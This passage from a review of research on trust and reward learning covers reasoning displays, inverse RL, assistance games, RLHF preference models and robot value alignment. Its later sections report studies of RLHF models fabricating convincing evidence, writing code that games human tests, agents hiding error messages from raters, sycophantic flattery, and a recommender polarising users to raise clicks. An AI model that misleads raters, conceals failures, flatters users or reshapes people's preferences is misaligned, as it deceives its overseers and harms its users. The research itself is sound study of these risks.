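| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones, so their trust was somewhat better calibrated. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument did increase acceptance of wrong answers, as explanations often did in the earlier experiments with other AI advisers. Arguments for and against were the only material that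 clearly reduced it, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the reduction was about seven judgments. The best groups judged only 60.4% of answers correctly.

People's impressions were a poor guide to which material was faithful. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote that argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones.

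Reasoning that people found unhelpful sometimes kept them from accepting wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, when people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of tools for displaying reasoning, some participants also became more doubtful after seeing repeated hesitation and self-checking in a model's reasoning, although most linked their trust to understanding the reasoning better. A summary may remove these warning signs. Palod and colleagues found that people who saw summaries judged 56.2% of answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for those who saw the full reasoning, a difference of only about eight judgments in 200.

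## How does an agent learn what people prefer?

Explanations and legible movements give people better information about an agent whose goal is already fixed. If the goal is wrong, this information can only help people notice the error. Developers can also have the agent learn the goal itself from people, in the form of a reward function.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A reward function has to put a number on everything that matters, and engineers leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most points by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The parcel robot's reward similarly has no penalty for blocking a doorway or soaking a parcel, so the robot will do either if that saves a step.

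Adding more terms helps, but somebody has to choose and weigh them. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, wrote reward functions for three tasks in a simulated fast jet, including one with 15 terms for landing. They spent several hours getting the three functions to produce sensible flying, and say that many other choices would have been equally reasonable. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, say that checking a finished reward function is as much of a problem as designing one. For a robot task such as scrambling an egg, it is hard even to start writing the reward function, because it has to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

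### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary RL starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high return. Inverse RL starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Since people make mistakes, many versions assume a noisily rational person, who usually chooses good actions but sometimes chooses worse ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · Q(state, action))

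A person with a high β nearly always takes the best action, and a person with a β of 0 acts at random.

Suppose the parcel robot sees a human porter in the same building take the dry corridor. The robot compares two hypotheses: the porter minds a fall as much as the designers did (−20 points), or not at all. If the porter minds falling, the corridor is worth 4 points to him or her and the hall 1.2. If not, the corridor is still worth 4 but the hall is worth 5.2. With β at 1, the porter would take the corridor 94% of the time under the first hypothesis and 23% under the second. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, one trip down the corridor makes it 80% likely that the porter minds falling, and a second trip makes it 94%.

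The robot can only consider the possibilities on its list, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A porter who did not mind falling, but valued the view from the corridor at 3 points, would usually make the same choice. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes how a learned reward can depend on irrelevant features that happen to occur alongside the important ones. A robot that had learned to value the view would do well until it worked in a building where the corridor with the view was wet.

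Inverse RL also usually assumes that people demonstrate a task by doing it efficiently, which may be a poor way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone who makes coffee efficiently does not show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

### Keeping the agent uncertain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the problem as a cooperative game, now often called an assistance game. The person and the robot both receive the reward

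R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts only with probabilities for its possible values, and has to earn a high reward without being sure what earns it. It can therefore gain by watching, asking and experimenting, and the person can gain by teaching, although the reward has no separate term for either.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumed the person was choosing as if alone would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person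 made one of each, the robot would infer near indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50 points. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 points on the person's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply earned the most reward. It learned best when it assumed a moderately noisy teacher, because a robot that assumes random behaviour can learn nothing from it, while too many reward functions predict the same path if the robot assumes perfect behaviour. An algorithm gave the demonstrations, so the experiment does not establish that real people teach this way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac,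 Gates and colleagues, 2017) used models from cognitive science to describe a person who chooses actions partly to teach and a robot that interprets them accordingly.

Assistance games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies used around ten possible reward settings or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a version in which the person and the robot interact repeatedly. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over everything the robot might believe is still too slow to do while the robot is working.

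### Learning from comparisons

The game becomes much simpler if the person can only state preferences, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes its method. The method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar shape. Earlier researchers had trained agents on people's rankings, but only for much simpler behaviour.

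Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network predicts. Software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The training program then adjusts the network to fit the answers so far, using the formula

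P(A over B) = logistic(return of A − return of B)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and the returns are sums of predicted rewards within the clips. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which adds up −log P for the answers people actually gave. If the network gives clip A an 88% chance and the person picks A, the loss is 0.13. If the person picks B, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes count heavily.

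With 700 human comparisons of short clips, agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's score, because people gave credit for getting closer to overtaking. In Q*bert, the agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though the researchers made those comparisons themselves. Developers of language models later applied the same method to whole responses instead of clips.

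People have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the comparisons captured only part of the true reward. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### What is a person comparing?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. For example, a delivery van might lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin (which it can collect only once) and gain 50 for reaching a goal 10 moves away. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

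| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 13 | 7 |
| Best possible return from there | 37 | 43 |
| Total | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Partial return favours A, with a probability of logistic(2), or about 0.88. But A leaves the van further from the 50 points, and most viewers would probably prefer B. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, therefore proposed a preference model based on regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best decisions:

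regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V* is the best return available from a state, and Q* is an action's Q-value under the best policy. The van could have earned 40 points from its starting position, so A wastes 4 of them and B wastes none. The probability of preferring A is now logistic(0 − 4), or about 0.02.

The two models also treat luck differently. Suppose somebody compares films of the parcel robot crossing the wet hall safely, for a return of 7, and taking the corridor, for a return of 4. The partial return model predicts a 95% chance that the person prefers the hall. If the choice of route is a single decision, the regret model predicts a 94% chance that they prefer the corridor, because choosing the hall has a regret of 2.8 whether or not the robot falls. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and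 on how the question is asked.

Knox and colleagues compared the models with real answers by teaching people the rules of a delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, and partial return gave them roughly 54%. Regret describes the answers better, but neither model comes close to predicting them individually. Regret also led to near-optimal agents more often when there were few comparisons, while both models led to near-optimal agents when there was plenty of data.

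The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they do not know the task well, and the learning program has to estimate the best possible return under every reward function it tries. The choice between the two models of preference matters less for language models when people judge one response at a time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the standard fine-tuning method follows from either model.

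### What comparisons cannot settle

Under the partial return model, even unlimited comparisons may fail to determine the goal. Suppose an error adds 2 points to every step of the parcel robot's learned reward, so that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Any two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But the robot now earns more the longer it stays out, so its best policy is never to deliver the parcel. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of varying length.

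Comparisons of outcomes can also show their order but not how far apart they are. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins the other half. It is worth taking if the win is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, though, someone who always picks the better outcome will rank a win above no gamble, and no gamble above a loss. Some inconsistency in people's choices helps show how far apart outcomes are, because people waver more often when two options are close.

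Knox and colleagues proved that regret avoids both problems. If people's preferences follow the regret model and the learner has unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, it will find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. In practice, people give a limited number of answers, and those answers follow the model only loosely. Both models also treat the person's reward function as fixed, although an agent's behaviour may change what people want.

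### Changing how people answer

If people's answers don't fit the formula, developers can look for a better formula or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, then tried to get some to judge clips by partial return and others by regret, while a control group got no steering. They wanted to change how people turned their values into answers without changing the values.

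One intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. Calculating these numbers requires the true reward function, so this was a proof of concept. Another trained people to work out one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

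| Intervention | Target | People (steered/control) | Significant shift towards target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
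| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9/9 | No | Yes |

Training people to use partial return changed their answers but led to worse agents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with that model. In the new game, where people judged a spaceship's path under different rewards, those who had learned to use partial return carried it over, but those who had learned to calculate regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble staying focused, and the researchers suspect that the calculations and a second set of rules tired them. They also had less room to improve, because people without any training already tended to follow regret. The untrained group's answers fitted regret better than the partial return group's answers fitted partial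 return.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Some participants answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider a clip's outcome, including the effect of luck, and where the van ended up. The question didn't significantly move people in that direction but significantly moved them towards regret, so although rewording a question is easy, its effect can be hard to predict.

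The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention, which left small groups. They judged whether the learned rewards were better by comparing performance curves, without a significance test. They could separate values from answers only because they had supplied the values. A company that trains its annotators has no true reward function to compare with, so it would find it hard to tell whether the training had made their answers clearer or changed what they were trying to express.

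### When people disagree

Annotators' preferences differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues in which annotators had wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often reached different judgments. In studies by Treiman and colleagues, people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would train an AI, because they wanted it to learn certain norms.

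Pooling the answers can hide such differences. If 60 out of 100 people choose a short response over a long one, the fitted reward is about 0.41 points higher for the short response, since logistic(0.41) is about 0.6. The result is the same whether everyone slightly prefers short responses but sometimes chooses long ones, or 60 people strongly want short ones and 40 strongly want long ones. An agent that maximises this reward will give everyone the short response, which suits people much less well in the second case because 40 of them strongly want the long one.

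People who know that an agent will combine their preferences may also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one office worker values a cool room at 3 points and another values a warm room at 2. An agent that maximises the total will choose the cool room, unless the second worker behaves as if warmth were worth 4. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) connect this problem to impossibility theorems about voting. They study a game in which people reveal their preferences by choosing options for themselves before the robot acts for everyone. Anyone who misleads the robot must then accept a worse option for themselves, which makes them less tempted to do it.

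### Showing people the learned reward

People can correct an agent's idea of what they want more easily if they can see it. The parcel robot that had wrongly learned to value the view would take the same corridor as the porter, so its behaviour would not look wrong. If it displayed its learned reward as "view: 3 points, falls: 0", the porter would spot the mistake at once. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people can teach more efficiently when they understand where the gaps are in what the agent has learned. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman) describes this as two-way communication, in which the agent infers the person's goals and explicitly tells them what it has inferred.

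The best way to explain a reward to people depends on how many features it has. In experiments for *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood rewards with more features less well and found the work more demanding. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but showing people all or nearly all of the details increased their workload. Simplified versions were the next most effective approach, and they reduced the workload when rewards were complex. The experiments tested understanding and did not measure how much better people would teach an agent as a result.

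A simplified version of a learned reward may omit the feature that is wrong. Bewley and colleagues avoid this by learning a reward that people can read in full. Their "reward tree" is a decision tree that assigns a reward to each moment of a flight, based on features such as distance or altitude. Agents trained with these trees performed competitively with agents trained with neural-network rewards. However, the comparisons between flights used to learn the rewards were generated with formulas instead of collected from pilots. The formulas used features that engineers had already chosen, and real pilots may care about something else. A readable reward also describes only what training encouraged, and the trained policy may still pursue it badly or in an unexpected way.

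## Does training on human preferences make an agent more trusted, or more trustworthy?

An agent trained on human preferences may win people's trust by serving them better, or by learning what pleases or convinces them even if its work gets no better. Researchers working with robots have mostly looked for the benefits of matching people's preferences, while those studying language models have found more of the dangers.

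### Robots that adopt a teammate's values

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people trust a robot more when it shares their priorities. Participants controlled a soldier who searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a robot adviser recommended going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot to provide protection. The soldier lost 5 points of health if they met a gunman without protection. The participant then decided what to do, saw the result and rated their trust in the adviser.

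People weigh health against time differently. The researchers expressed this as a reward function with one unknown number, w, between 0 and 1:

reward = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost)

The adviser could estimate w by inverse RL from each decision to follow or reject its recommendation. Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the adviser. One version ignored the participant's values, one learned them but still based its recommendations on its own, and one adopted them.

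In the first experiment, with 30 students, the adviser started with a good estimate of w based on similar people in an earlier study. In the second, with 24 students, it initially treated every value of w as equally likely.

| | Ignored the person's values | Learned but did not adopt them | Adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good estimate: advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
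| Good estimate: team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No estimate: advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No estimate: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the adviser started with no estimate of their values, people put much more trust in the version that adopted those values, followed its advice more often and found the work less demanding. Learning their values without acting on them had almost no effect. When the adviser started with a good estimate, adopting people's values made no significant difference to trust, probably because there was little left to correct. In this case people were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that ignored their values, and Bhat and colleagues suggest that adapting may have made it less predictable.

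Team performance combined the health and time remaining, weighted by each participant's stated priorities. It did not differ significantly between versions in either experiment. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), reporting on the same 24 students in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that the screen usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same with every adviser. The adaptive version learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. This may have saved them effort, but it is not evidence that the advice improved their decisions.

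The 2024 paper also adds a simulation of when a difference in values matters. Here meeting a gunman without protection costs 10 points of health, and waiting for protection costs 10 points of time. If the chance of a gunman is p, going straight in costs 10 · w · p on average and waiting costs 10 · (1 − w). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

p > (1 − w) / w

For someone with w at 0.7, waiting is worthwhile at any site where the chance of a threat is above 43%. An adviser with w at 0.5 would never think it worthwhile. The two disagree only at dangerous sites, which fits the simulation's finding that mismatched values harmed trust only a little when threats were rare and much more when they were common. The students faced gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, so their results apply to a fairly dangerous task.

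In the simulation, trust sometimes stayed low even when the person and the adviser shared the same values. This happened when both were extremely cautious and threats were rare. The adviser recommended protection against possible threats, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and the protection usually turned out to be unnecessary.

### Following preferences and offering encouragement

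A robot may be easier to understand if it moves the way people asked it to. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, using a method called Preference Shielding. A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot takes it. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. It then switches to the action the person would prefer if that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high. When the shield changes an action, the robot explains why by contrasting the two actions.

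Early in training, when the Q-values are still poor estimates, the person's preference can change the robot's behaviour a good deal. In simulations, two of the four preferences sped up learning and two slowed it. Once the robot has accurate Q-values and picks the best action, the preference can only break ties. If someone asked the parcel robot to use the hall, it would still take the corridor, because the hall's Q-value is 1.2 and the corridor's is 4.0.

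In the experiment, 26 people placed a goal and some obstacles on a grid and told a robot which way to go round, or which side of the grid to favour. Each person then saw four versions of the robot: one that only followed preferences, one that only gave explanations, one that did both and one that did neither. They rated how well they understood each version's movements, how well they could predict what it would do next, and how far it behaved as they expected.

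The version that followed preferences and explained itself had a significantly higher combined score than each of the others. Explanations alone scored no better than ordinary RL. Preferences alone scored higher than explanations alone, but not significantly higher than ordinary RL. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people may have felt disregarded by a robot that explained itself but ignored what they had asked for. The journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (2025), reports the same main findings. People also rated the version with both features as safer and more comfortable to be with. All these results are ratings, so they do not show that people could predict the robot's next move.

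Trust can also rise when a robot responds to how a person seems to be getting on, even if it has learned nothing about their preferences. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 29 people solved two puzzles with a small talking robot. A neutral version answered questions and checked in after long silences. A responsive version also offered help when people seemed stuck and encouraged them with remarks such as "You're asking great questions!" The researchers designed this behaviour themselves rather than training it on preferences.

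Speech recognition failed so badly in five sessions that the main analysis left them out. Among the other 24 people, average trust on a 100-point scale was 67 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On a second questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. Their puzzle answers were 66% correct with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, but this difference was not statistically significant. When all 29 people were included, the estimated gain in trust on the first scale fell from about 15 points to 7, and it could plausibly have been zero.

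The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been a reasonable response to better help and some a response to praise, but the study cannot separate the two.

### How approval and accuracy come apart

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of people's judgments. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training will encourage that kind of answer, whether or not anyone intended it.

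Suppose raters approve 80% of a language model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, raters approve 60% of its answers. If it then learns to write more persuasively, so that raters approve 65% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 72.5%, although it is still right only half the time. To reach that rate without more persuasive writing, it would have to be right about 81% of the time. If persuasive writing is easier to learn than the subject, training will probably favour persuasion.

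Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people checked programs in roughly the same way.

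They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
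| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one condition, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed more thorough ones. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes in judging them.

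*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identified serious problems with the earlier paper's training. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

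Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but training no longer made it worse. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. By their account, Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

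The criticism weakens the 2024 experiment as evidence about well-run RLHF, but does not show that better training removes the problem. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so the new model's wrong answers may still have become more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

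### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model that judges an argument without the passage is an extreme case of a wider problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches an agent when raters cannot see everything it did. Their work is mainly mathematical. They assume that a rater who sees only some observations o imagines what might have happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected return:

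apparent return(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, B(s | o) is how likely the rater thinks it is, and G(s) is its true return. Standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise the apparent return.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4 because it is harder to repair. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log shows every success.

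Leaving errors visible is worth 1.5 points on average, and hiding them is worth 1. But when the log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater has to guess what happened. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent did not try, they value that outcome at −0.4 on average. Hiding errors then appears to return 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 2.8, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. Leaving errors visible would score higher only if the rater were more than 75% sure that such a log meant a hidden failure.

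Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes raters overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so gets a higher apparent return. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive them.

A very suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If raters assume that a quiet log means no work, the agent may produce long reports that nobody wants to read, much as a doctoral student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy RLHF settles on must show at least one of these two faults if it is not truly the best policy and the best policy does not have the highest apparent return. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

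### Flattery

A rater who sees everything may still prefer an answer for the wrong reason. One such reason is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is justified. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of release because the model had become too flattering. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

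Users' ratings differ from the judgments in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where readers earned a bonus for being correct and so had a reason to look for mistakes. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel may simply want support. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models on average found the writer not at fault in 51% of those posts. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed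 to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the main character was wrong, then read an AI response that either supported the character or did not. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

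After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger, at 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people also rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people became less willing to repair the relationship.

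These results compare two kinds of AI advice, so some of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic model making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in three experiments with 2,405 people in total, published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested finished models, so their results do not show how much of the sycophancy came from RLHF. Newer models may flatter people more or less than those tested.

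### Possible remedies

Developers can reward accuracy directly when they have a way to check it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This works for programs with thorough tests or questions with an answer key. It is much harder with advice about a quarrel, which has no agreed correct answer.

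Another approach is to give raters more information. Language models can write critiques, generate tests or debate each other before a human judge. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters ask the agent about what they could not see, but this helps only if the agent answers truthfully, and nobody had found a reliable way to ensure that.

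If raters cannot see everything, the training program can account for what they missed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four, while the adjusted method learned the best one in three. In the fourth, the log looked the same after a successful installation whether or not the agent had used the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons could show how the rater valued each case. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to know than those of simulated raters.

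Detecting misleading answers after training has been less promising. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from Wen and colleagues' model, a probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished misleading programs from honest mistakes.

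Cheng and colleagues call for changes to the incentives that reward sycophancy. Their live experiment shows that developers can build a model that endorses users less, but they might not want to release it because participants rated it lower, trusted it less and were less keen to use it again.

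## Why would a reward-maximising agent change what people want?

A news app that earns a point for every click can raise its score by getting better at finding articles that its readers like, or by changing its readers so that they click more easily. The designers probably wanted better recommendations, but the reward function counts clicks gained either way.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that a program causes in its own inputs. An app causes such a shift if its articles change readers' interests or drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

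The problem remains when an agent learns its reward function from people. RLHF and most similar methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function for the agent to learn. If the agent's actions can alter that function, the agent may get more reward by changing what the person wants than by providing it.

### A recommender that polarises its users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that recommenders trained with RL might learn to change their users, because RL credits an action with its later effects as well as its immediate ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested the idea on simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing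 articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

Showing this user only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the 75% limit, showing those first and then 22 left-wing articles would bring 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

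The agent found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and then it switched to left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised, and the agent showed that user what they already liked.

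Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies of social media users, so the experiment is evidence about what RL will exploit, not about how people react to news. The strategy may also have earned the agent little extra reward. Total reward was similar for a simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one, although its random choices would also have polarised users slightly. Even so, the agent learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

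### A model in which preferences can change

In this simulation the goal was always clicks. The problem is harder when designers want the agent to satisfy people and must decide which of a person's changing preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she would be easier to satisfy if she were content with bad habits than if she kept good habits and stayed anxious.

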